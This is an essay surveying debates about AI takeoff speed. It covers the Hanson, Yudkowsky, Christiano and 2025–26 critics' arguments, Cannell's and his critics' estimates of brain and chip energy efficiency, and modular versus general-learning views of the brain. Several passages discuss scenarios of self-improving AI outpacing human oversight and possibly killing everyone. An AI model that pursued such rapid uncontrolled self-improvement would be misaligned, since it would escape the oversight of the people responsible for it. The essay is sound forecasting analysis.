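Robin Hanson argued in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that a capable mind consists mostly of content, meaning a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and technique. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the basic design that lets a mind acquire and use that content. If Hanson is right, no single insight will transform an AI. A project that gets ahead in one area will still want to buy or copy what others have worked out in other areas, so improvements will spread and many projects will advance together. Hanson accepted that AI could eventually make the whole economy grow far faster, but he didn't believe that one small team's machine could outgrow everyone else in a few weeks.

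Developments since then have partly supported each side. The approach behind Cyc, a hand-written database that Hanson admired, lost to a few general methods that let neural networks learn content for themselves. But the networks needed an enormous amount of content, most of it written by people, and no developer has moved far ahead of all the others.

Paul Christiano revived the gradualist case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any decisive AI first. That version would already transform the economy and give its owners almost as great a military advantage, so the decisive AI would arrive in a world that had been changing rapidly for some time. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that most of the disagreement is about this earlier period, before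 anyone has powerful AI.

This is why Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and likewise doubles over eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows at roughly 3%. His slow takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth the world has ever seen, even before its most dramatic part.

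History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but the earlier period includes the spread of farming, one of the few changes in history comparable to AI.

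Even a gradual takeoff might look sudden when measured by economic output, because output can lag behind capability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but makes up so little of the economy that total growth hardly changes until AI is about to transform it. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky forecast that growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, so there might never be a one-year doubling to measure.

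Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their exchange, puts his chance of a fast one at about a third. He went further in a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he now sees maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. His main short-term worry, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI development is increasingly automated, which will rapidly add to the quality and quantity of labor going into it.

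Weaker AI came first, as Christiano predicted, but it hasn't transformed the economy. World output has come nowhere near doubling in the past four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

### The critics of 2025 and 2026

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. All three are founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They reject the idea of a sharp line between a time when AI is too weak to kill us and a time when it is too strong to stop. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through the same range, giving people a chance to notice problems and fix them. They accept that AI could become extremely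 powerful, but deny that this will happen suddenly or that its motives will be alien.

Even a takeoff lasting eight months would pass through every stage in between. Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released each version, saw what went wrong and fixed it. That took seven years. If AI advanced as far in a few months, developers would have time for far fewer fixes. The hope that iteration will keep AI safe therefore depends on a slow takeoff, and the essay gives little reason to expect one beyond the observation that most technologies develop step by step.

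In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that a fast takeoff needs a closed loop in which models keep producing better models. Each round must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not cancel the gains. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development and might soon be able to replace most remote workers. But he expects so much friction that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

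One source of friction is that AI does best when it has a single number to improve. A research agent can lower a model's error on a test, but a leading model has to be good at many things. Lambert says more than 90% of the work in the later stages of training goes into the last 1–3% of performance. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were excited about software that would automatically find better neural network designs, but that software never changed his job.

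He also expects little from adding more agents. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speedup from n workers when a fraction p of a job can be split among them:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of AI research can be split among agents, even 10,000 of them make it just under ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. Lambert gives the example of a researcher who gets a lot out of three or four agents, struggles to direct 30 or 40, and couldn't think of tasks for 300. This is good evidence about human managers, but weaker evidence about a laboratory where AI also assigns the work. Lambert says AI managers will soon have the same problem but doesn't explain why. His last reason to expect slower progress is that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Those people could slow a takeoff a great deal if they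 wanted to.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even with no humans in it. Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply that the loop is strong enough. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Like Lambert, he denies only the premise that research can be reinvested without strongly diminishing returns.

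The last group accepts more of the case for a fast takeoff than its reputation suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to run their own tests for it. They argue that people and organizations will adapt more slowly than AI improves, and that this slower adaptation will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

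All of that could be true during a fast takeoff, with AI already far beyond any human scientist while its first drug was still in trials. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and that would count against a fast takeoff. If AI research is mostly open-ended, AI could master the checkable parts and still need people to do the rest, so it would never be able to improve itself without them.

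### Where the two sides part

Cannell and Yudkowsky argued hardest about the physics of brains and nanotechnology, but the current disagreement about takeoff speed hardly involves either. There is also little dispute about whether AI will surpass people or whether it already helps to improve itself.

The largest disagreement is about what better software can do with a fixed stock of chips. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put this question to Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. Erdil said he differed from both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI uses the same computing power more and more efficiently and might fit ten years of progress into six months. He gave it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while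 Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that even the lower figure justified serious planning. The answer depends partly on how much room for better software is left once AI can do a researcher's job, and on whether useful experiments need more computing power as models grow.

People also disagree about whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls this the most important link in the argument. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't settle the question. Doubters say AI would still have to collect data in each new field, because even great skill at AI research wouldn't supply data about running a factory, for example.

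Christiano expected weaker AI to reshape the economy well before any decisive system arrived, while Yudkowsky thought it might have almost no visible effect on the economy until then. Which of them is right affects how much warning people get and whether they have good AI tools of their own when they face the most powerful systems.

The remaining disagreement is about how quickly intellectual ability turns into physical change. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. To measure this disagreement, she asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. People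 could agree about everything that happens inside the data center and still give answers as different as two and a hundred.

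## How close brains and chips are to physical limits

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it wastes nearly all of that power, while Jacob Cannell thinks no ordinary computer could do the same work on much less. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) explains why this disagreement might matter for takeoff. If brains are six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, computers could keep improving by about that much after the first AI matched a brain, and an intelligence explosion could fit decades of such progress into much less time. If brains are already close to the limits, computers will have little room left to improve once an AI matches a brain.

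### The least energy a computation can use

Physics sets a minimum on the energy it takes to erase information. Suppose a memory cell holds a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell loses. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, which gives

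Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry, calls the result "somewhat disputed", but both sides of the argument about brains accept it.

The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces research on such reversible computing back to Charles Bennett's 1973 work. Brains and commercial chips are irreversible and constantly erase bits.

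To compare the brain with the limit, we need to count its operations. One obvious choice is to count pulses arriving at synapses, which happens between 10^14 and 10^15 times a second across the whole brain. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by those rates gives between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-13 joules per event. If each event were equivalent to erasing one bit, the brain would be using 7 million to 70 million times the minimum energy.

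Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gave a smaller figure, about half a million. He contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, ATP, at close to perfect efficiency. The enzyme is more than 1.5 billion years old. Brains are newer, and their neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across the cell membrane after each pulse. He concluded that "biology is simply not that efficient", and that the brain's software, which is newer still, must be inefficient too.

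The passage doesn't show how he arrived at half a million, but we can work backward. Half a million times the limit is 1.5 × 10^-15 joules per operation, and 20 watts is enough for about 1.3 × 10^16 such operations per second. That would be 13 to 130 bits for each event at a synapse. This is reasonable if a synapse does something more complicated than switch on or off, so his figure differs from the simple division above because he counts something different as one operation.

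### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell makes three additions to the minimum, the first of which is for reliability. Random heat can flip a bit, and the usual protection is an energy barrier between the 0 state and the 1 state. The chance that heat carries the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). One electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, and the Landauer limit is just under 0.02 eV. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 eV fails about 2% of the time, and a barrier of 1 eV fails about once in 10^17 tries. Chips switch so often that they need a barrier close to 1 eV. Cannell therefore assumes about 1 eV for a reliable bit, around fifty times the Landauer limit, and 0.1 eV for a noisy one.

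Cannell next adds the energy a synapse needs for its computation. In an artificial neural network, each connection multiplies an incoming number by a stored weight. Cannell thinks a synapse does much the same using an analog quantity, the number of charged particles that cross the membrane. With N particles, the random variation is about √N, so a receiver can tell apart about √N levels. Eight bits of precision means 256 levels, which takes 256², or about 65,000 particles, and Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second use 0.1 to 1 watt.

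This minimum is about 350,000 times the Landauer limit. So Cannell and Yudkowsky get similar multiples, but Yudkowsky counts the extra energy as waste, while Cannell thinks most of it is needed for precision. The minimum depends heavily on how much precision synapses need. Cannell cites direct measurements of about five bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Five bits would take only about 1,000 (32²) particles. He prefers eight bits because artificial networks seem to need five to eight bits per weight while learning, and because the most precise synapses would account for most of the energy.

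Last, Cannell adds the energy used by wiring. He divides a wire into tiles about a nanometer long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron, and counts the energy of one bit each time a signal moves from one tile to the next. At 1 eV per tile, this comes to about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimeter, close to what real chip wires use. Brains and chips are both mostly wiring by volume. Cannell's figures imply that a brain has about a million kilometers of wiring, with each wire carrying about ten bits a second, which would require at least about 1 watt.

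This adds up to a minimum of 1 to 2 watts. Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts for computation and concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. The table uses 20 watts and the range of synaptic events above to show how the answer changes with the definition of an operation.

| What one synaptic event is worth | Least energy for it (joules) | Brain's use as a multiple of that |
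|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^-21 | 7 million to 70 million |
| Erasing two 8-bit numbers | 5 × 10^-20 | 400,000 to 4 million |
| Switching one reliable bit at 1 eV | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| One 8-bit analog multiplication | 10^-15 | 20 to 200 |
| The same multiplication plus Cannell's wiring | 2 × 10^-15 to 10^-14 | 10 to 20 |

Yudkowsky objected that he couldn't see how the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. To transmit one pulse, a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and takes them back up, while thousands of ions flow through membranes and have to be pumped out again. Each step is irreversible. Cannell answered that an analog multiplier needs many charge carriers to overcome noise. He agreed that the synapse would be hugely wasteful if it only combined two single bits, but he thinks it also stores a weight,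 multiplies by it and updates it as the brain learns.

### The rebuttals

Critics disputed each addition. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous physics writer DaemonicSigil pointed out that a computer can store a bit behind a high energy barrier without losing that energy when it erases the bit, because it can lower the barrier first and recover most of the energy. DaemonicSigil later simulated such an erasure. It failed about once in 10^15 tries and used 0.81 kT, against a theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT. It was slow, taking about 1,200 times as long as the particle representing the bit typically took to jump between states.

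Michael Frank, a leading researcher in reversible computing, agreed in the discussion that careful erasure can get closer to the minimum than conventional circuits do, but said it takes more time. He also warned that most analyses leave out the energy needed to operate the barriers, which can be substantial.

DaemonicSigil argued that nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analog. Erasing two 8-bit numbers takes 16 × 0.02 eV, or 0.32 eV, while Cannell's analog multiplication takes about 6,000 eV. But the smaller figure covers only the two inputs, and an ordinary digital multiplier also produces and erases many intermediate bits. To avoid using energy to erase those bits, the machine would have to run some of its steps backward, so the comparison is between a brain and a reversible computer.

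Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible machines. In his view, reversible ones need extra space and time to keep track of bits they can't erase, and errors build up because nothing clears them away at each step. When another reader told him that "near thermodynamic limits" suggested something stronger, he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". The distinction matters because a limit on conventional computers may be avoidable if somebody works out how to build a reversible one, while a thermodynamic limit is probably permanent.

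The longest argument was about wires, and Cannell had the weaker case. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy per nanometer. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already accepted this for light and superconductors, but claimed that a normal wire loses energy at every tile along its length.

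Steven Byrnes explained why it needn't in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A wire inside a chip is so short that when the voltage rises at one end, it rises along the whole length at almost the same moment. The tiles never hold different bits, so nothing copies a bit from one tile to the next or erases it along the way.

Byrnes thinks it is a coincidence that chip wires use as much energy as Cannell's model predicts. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so engineers run the wires at that voltage too, although a signal on the wire would stand out clearly from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so chips use roughly a million times more energy on their wires than the signals require. Researchers have proposed tiny voltage converters and mechanical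 switches that would allow lower voltages, and have built some laboratory prototypes, but Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to mass-produce them soon.

Another reader, spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, checked the claim against the example of a coaxial cable. A 100-meter cable carrying 1 watt at 5 gigahertz loses about 0.9 watts as heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, it could carry 160 billion bits a second. It would then use about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, 200 times below the lowest figure in Cannell's model. Cannell answered that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules, and that thick cables wouldn't fit inside a chip or a brain. Both are good reasons to doubt that anyone will wire a chip this way, but neither shows that physics sets a minimum energy for each nanometer a bit travels.

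A contest prompted much of this exchange. In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which offered money to anyone who would examine Cannell's technical claims in depth. More than a hundred comments followed, and that July he gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil. Cannell paid part of the prize money himself. The prizes rewarded new technical arguments, so winning one didn't mean the winner was right. But Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, said he had become much more skeptical of it and that the tile model was probably invalid. He still found Cannell's account of the trade-offs between speed, memory and heat useful.

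### Where the brain's energy goes

Neuroscientists have measured some of what both sides were estimating. In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin added up the energy that signaling uses in the rodent brain. They estimated how many ions enter a cell during each kind of signal, then calculated the energy needed to pump them out, knowing that the pump uses one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions it removes. Sending pulses took 47% of the signaling energy, the currents that those pulses set off in receiving cells took 34%, and keeping cells ready to fire took 13%.

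Attwell and Laughlin also estimated that releasing one packet of neurotransmitter, including its effects on the receiving cell, uses about 160,000 molecules of ATP. Each molecule supplies around 8 × 10^-20 joules, so a packet takes about 1.3 × 10^-14 joules, or about four million times the Landauer limit. That is close to the bottom of the range we got by dividing the brain's 20 watts among its synapses, even though this calculation starts from individual ions.

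Some of this machinery is more efficient than Attwell and Laughlin assumed. Based on the giant nerve fiber of the squid, they assumed that a pulse lets in about four times as much sodium as it needs. In 2009, Henrik Alle and colleagues measured pulses in rat brain cells and found that these let in only about 1.3 times the minimum. Evolution therefore seems to have come close to the most efficient pulse possible for a cell that signals by moving sodium through a membrane. Cannell has this kind of efficiency in mind, but it doesn't show how little energy a device could use to send the same message by some other method.

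In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert drew up a different energy budget, for the human cortex. They separated computation (a neuron combining its incoming signals) from communication (sending pulses and releasing neurotransmitter). Computation used about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. Cannell was therefore right to expect that moving information would take more energy than processing it.

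Levy and Calvert's results also count against Cannell. They calculated that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the lowest possible energy. Their estimate of 0.1 watts for computation in the whole cortex is no more than the low end of Cannell's minimum for synaptic multiplication. If that estimate and Cannell's minimum were both right and measured the same thing, the cortex would be operating below a limit that Cannell thinks it can at best approach. They don't measure quite the same thing, since Levy and Calvert count the release of neurotransmitter as communication, but the comparison suggests that Cannell's figure of eight bits of precision is too high.

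### How much computing a brain is worth

The most careful attempt to convert a brain's activity into FLOP/s is Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2020 after consulting more than thirty experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. One of his methods estimates the FLOP/s needed to reproduce the brain's known mechanisms, such as signals crossing synapses and the processes that determine whether a neuron fires. Another takes the computation engineers already use to imitate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain.

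Carlsmith also used the Landauer limit to estimate an upper bound on the brain's computation. A brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 10^22 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but the other methods give lower estimates anyway.

He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are estimates of what would suffice, and the true minimum could be far lower because the best way to do a task may be very different from the brain's.

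Carlsmith also warns against asking how many operations a brain performs, because the word "operation" has no fixed meaning. A brain opens and closes far more ion channels per second than it sends pulses through synapses, so anyone who counts only the pulses has to justify that choice. The same problem affects the whole dispute about the Landauer limit, because calculating the brain's energy per operation means dividing its power, which we can measure, by its operations per second, which depend on a theory of what the brain is computing.

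### How far chips can still improve

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that data centers installed in large numbers during 2025, draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. That is about 2 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or about 75 million times the Landauer limit. The B300, which followed later that year, draws about 1,400 watts and can do about 15 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second, or just under 10^-13 joules per operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so a B200 uses about 4 × 10^-13 joules to do what Cannell thinks a synapse does. On that measure, the brain is between two and twenty times as efficient as the chip.

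In practice the chip does worse, because it also has to fetch its data. *Brain Efficiency* gives the example of a network with as many connections as a brain has synapses, which stores about 10^15 bits. If those bits sit in memory three centimeters away from the processor, moving them all once takes 3,000 joules, and doing so a hundred times a second takes 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids this energy use by keeping each weight in the synapse that uses it. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

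Designers can reduce the problem by putting memory closer to the arithmetic or by fetching a weight once and using it for many copies of a network. But chips won't reach their theoretical limits soon. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the least energy that conventional chips could use to switch transistors and send signals through wires, plus the least they could lose to leaking current. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. Cannell thought the chips of 2021 were only a factor of ten to a hundred from their limits, and he doubted that engineers would improve energy efficiency even tenfold.

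At the recent pace, a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would take more than two decades. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, used about 2.4 × 10^-12 joules for a 16-bit operation, and the B200, from roughly seven years later, uses about 4.4 × 10^-13, which makes it a little over five times as efficient. AI engineers might work much faster, but factories would still have to make every new design. Gains beyond 200-fold would require a different kind of machine, such as a reversible computer or a chip whose wires run at a thousandth of the usual voltage.

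### What a gigawatt buys

As Habryka pointed out, an AI can make up for poor efficiency by being bigger. One reader commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* illustrated this by comparing a bird with a jet. The bird may use less energy per mile, but that doesn't help if what matters is top speed or the number of passengers.

One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and enough to power 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. If each B200 in a data center uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips. At 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s each, they perform about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in total. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, this is equivalent to about 1.1 million brains.

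| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Brains' worth of computing in one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 110 million |
| 10^15 | 1.1 million |
| 10^17 | 11,000 |
| 10^21 | 1 |

The chips will never run at their peak rate all the time, so the real numbers would be a few times lower. The calculation also assumes software as good as the brain's. The uncertainty about how much a brain computes is far larger than the difference in efficiency between brains and chips. In the first three rows, one site could run at least as many minds as a large research organization has staff. The energy bill would be an obstacle only in the last row, which Carlsmith considers unlikely.

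Cannell did a similar calculation for the whole world. He allowed 20 kilowatts for each AI, a thousand times what a brain uses, and pointed out that the world's entire 5 terawatts of power would support only 250 million of them. That is far fewer than the eight billion people alive, but far more than the number of AI researchers. Byrnes, commenting on the prize announcement, noted that at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts costs two dollars an hour, which is less than the minimum wage where he lives. He expects the world to run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity, and Cannell agreed that chips were by far the tighter limit.

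Energy does matter for a machine that has to carry its own power supply. Cannell thinks this is partly why robots lag behind chatbots, and expects them to keep lagging until engineers build chips that work more like brains.

### Whether machines can think much faster

Machines can also take steps faster than neurons. Cannell estimates the difference at about a millionfold, with neurons taking a thousand steps a second and machines a billion, but he thinks slowness is a sensible way for the brain to use its limited energy. If each operation uses the same energy, power rises in proportion to speed. He estimates that an artificial brain using 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. A brain-sized device giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

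A data center can spread that heat over a large building, though signals then have farther to go. At half the speed of light, a signal takes about 0.7 microseconds to cross a 100-meter hall. The fastest signals in a brain take about a millisecond to cross 10 centimeters. So a machine that filled the hall could still coordinate its parts more than a thousand times as fast as a brain. With hardware as efficient as Cannell's artificial brain, a gigawatt could run 100 million minds at the brain's speed, or 100,000 at a thousand times that speed.

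Today's chips can't make that trade so freely. A B200 has about 192 gigabytes of memory and can read 8 terabytes a second, so reading all of its memory takes 24 milliseconds. A brain with 10^14 synapses, each storing five bits, holds about 60 terabytes, enough to fill more than 300 of these chips. A network of that size that uses every connection at every step could run only about 40 steps a second on them, which is slower than a busy neuron fires. The chips would have enough spare arithmetic capacity to run over a hundred copies of the network, since all the copies can use each weight as it is read.

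Developers could speed up a single copy by spreading it over more chips, so that each chip has less to read. They could also use a smaller network. Today's language models, which have far fewer connections than a brain has synapses, already write faster than people. But for a network as big as a brain, current hardware is better suited to running many copies at moderate speed than one copy at enormous speed. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 times human speed is physically possible, but reaching it would probably take chips that keep their memory next to their arithmetic, as brains do.

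### What follows for takeoff

If Cannell is right about the brain, the first human-level AI systems will be expensive, so their owners will be able to run fewer copies. That would slow the first rounds of self-improvement somewhat, but it wouldn't prevent them if a single site had even 10,000 brains' worth of computing.

Chip limits matter more toward the end of a takeoff. Once AI researchers have found most of the available software improvements, further growth has to come from more or better chips. If conventional chips can improve only another 200-fold, those improvements will run out sooner than Yudkowsky's figure of six orders of magnitude implies, and AI will have to grow mainly by building more chips.

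Cannell thinks his narrower claim is enough, because he is answering a scenario in which an AI on ordinary chips quickly makes itself vastly more efficient. He compares his task to checking whether a particular bomb test will set fire to the atmosphere, which doesn't require proving that no future weapon could. Some critics replied that a takeoff needs only one loophole, and that an AI slightly smarter than people might find it by designing better hardware. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI can't go far beyond us, but a weaker one to Cannell's doubts about a takeoff of hours or days, since better hardware would take time to make.

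Yudkowsky and Cannell both used the brain's energy efficiency as evidence of how well it thinks. Yudkowsky cited the brain's wasted heat as a sign that evolution does sloppy work, and inferred that our thinking must also be far from the best possible. Cannell argued that evolution had produced efficient hardware and had just as long to improve the learning methods that run on it. But evolution has had more than half a billion years to refine nerve cells, and perhaps a few million to adapt them to language and abstract reasoning. The efficiency of a synapse, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well designed the reasoning built on it is.

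## Whether the brain is a patchwork or a general learner

Energy use is a poor guide to how well the brain thinks, so better evidence has to come from how the brain is organized and how it learns. According to the evolved modularity view, the mind is a collection of specialized mechanisms, each shaped by evolution for its task. According to the universal learning view, the brain, especially the cortex, runs one general learning method whose power grows with scale. Yudkowsky started from evolved modularity and Cannell from universal learning, which explains much of their disagreement about headroom, the distance between present performance and the best that is physically or mathematically possible.

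### The mind as a set of evolved tools

The classic statement of evolved modularity is *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. They argued against the idea that a child's mind is close to a blank slate that culture fills in. In their view, the mind consists of information-processing mechanisms that natural selection produced in ancestral environments. Many of these mechanisms solve one kind of problem, such as choosing a mate, learning a language, dealing with relatives or cooperating, and have a good deal of built-in content about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* makes the common comparison between such a mind and a Swiss Army knife. Tooby and Cosmides described many of the mechanisms this way, but not all, so their theory leaves room for some general learning.

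Yudkowsky built on this in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), where he called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed much of AI's early failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything. He thought neural networks, among other tools, were useful but no substitute for a whole mind.

Yudkowsky's case for headroom begins with the fact that natural selection can't plan. A change spreads only if it helps right away, so small improvements accumulate, while reorganizations that need several changes at once almost never happen. He wrote, "Evolution never refactors its code", using the programmers' term for restructuring a program without changing what it does. His example was the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. A spare word could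 stand for a new amino acid, but reassigning it would damage every gene that already contains it, unless millions of other changes happened at the same time.

He also argued that deliberate reasoning is too recent for the rest of the brain to have adapted to it. By his estimate, modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is long enough to adjust existing traits but not to build complicated new ones. We can't watch ourselves form a concept, for instance, or move processing power from vision to arithmetic when our eyes are shut. An AI might do both, and might perceive computer code as directly as we perceive a face. Yudkowsky expected the brain's low-level details to be very well tuned, probably better than a team of programmers could manage, but its overall design to be poor.

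### The mind as one learning method

Cannell sets out the opposite view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) and traces it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has much the same simple structure everywhere. If the areas for seeing, hearing and planning are built alike, they may all learn in the same way and differ mainly in what they are connected to.

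In Cannell's version, the inborn parts of the mind are the learning and reward systems, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. People learn everything else, including language, logic and how to recognize faces. He thinks the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, route information between cortical areas so that the brain can string simple operations together into something like a program. A brain area can be large without needing many genetic instructions. The primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but growth can produce them by repeating one pattern.

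In 2013 Yudkowsky cited the fact that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads as a sign of how poorly designed we are. Cannell instead thinks people have most such failings because they haven't had the time or motivation to learn the skills.

The two views also suggest different ways to build something smarter. If the brain is a patchwork, an engineer could get large gains by cleaning up its design, whereas if it is a general learner, there isn't much to clean up and most gains come from scale. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell says that once a learning method basically works, the intelligence it produces is proportional to the computation used to train it.

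Neither inference is very secure. A patchwork could be slow to improve, because each mechanism might need its own redesign. A learning method can also be general without being the best one possible. Byrnes accepts most of Cannell's picture of the cortex and still expects a very fast takeoff, since he thinks nobody has found the cortex's method yet. Even Cannell wrote in 2015 that human-level AI "may appear suddenly" once networks approached the size of a brain. Knowing which account is right would therefore help us predict where improvements are likely to come from, but much less how fast they would arrive.

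### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The most famous evidence for universal learning comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. His group took newborn ferrets and cut the normal inputs to the part of the thalamus that relays sound to the cortex. Nerve fibers from the eyes grew into that part instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and recorded which parts of the auditory cortex responded. In normal visual cortex, each cell prefers stripes at a particular angle, and cells with similar preferences sit together in an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex had developed both features. Its cells were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, but its map was cruder. It had 1.1 pinwheels (points around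 which the preferred angles rotate) per square millimeter, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Its long-range connections were also intermediate between those of normal auditory and normal visual cortex. Visual input had therefore changed the tissue a great deal, but had not turned it into ordinary visual cortex.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the animals could use this vision. They learned to respond differently to lights and sounds, and they treated a light as a light even when only the rewired pathway could detect it. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The rewired ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than normal ferrets can.

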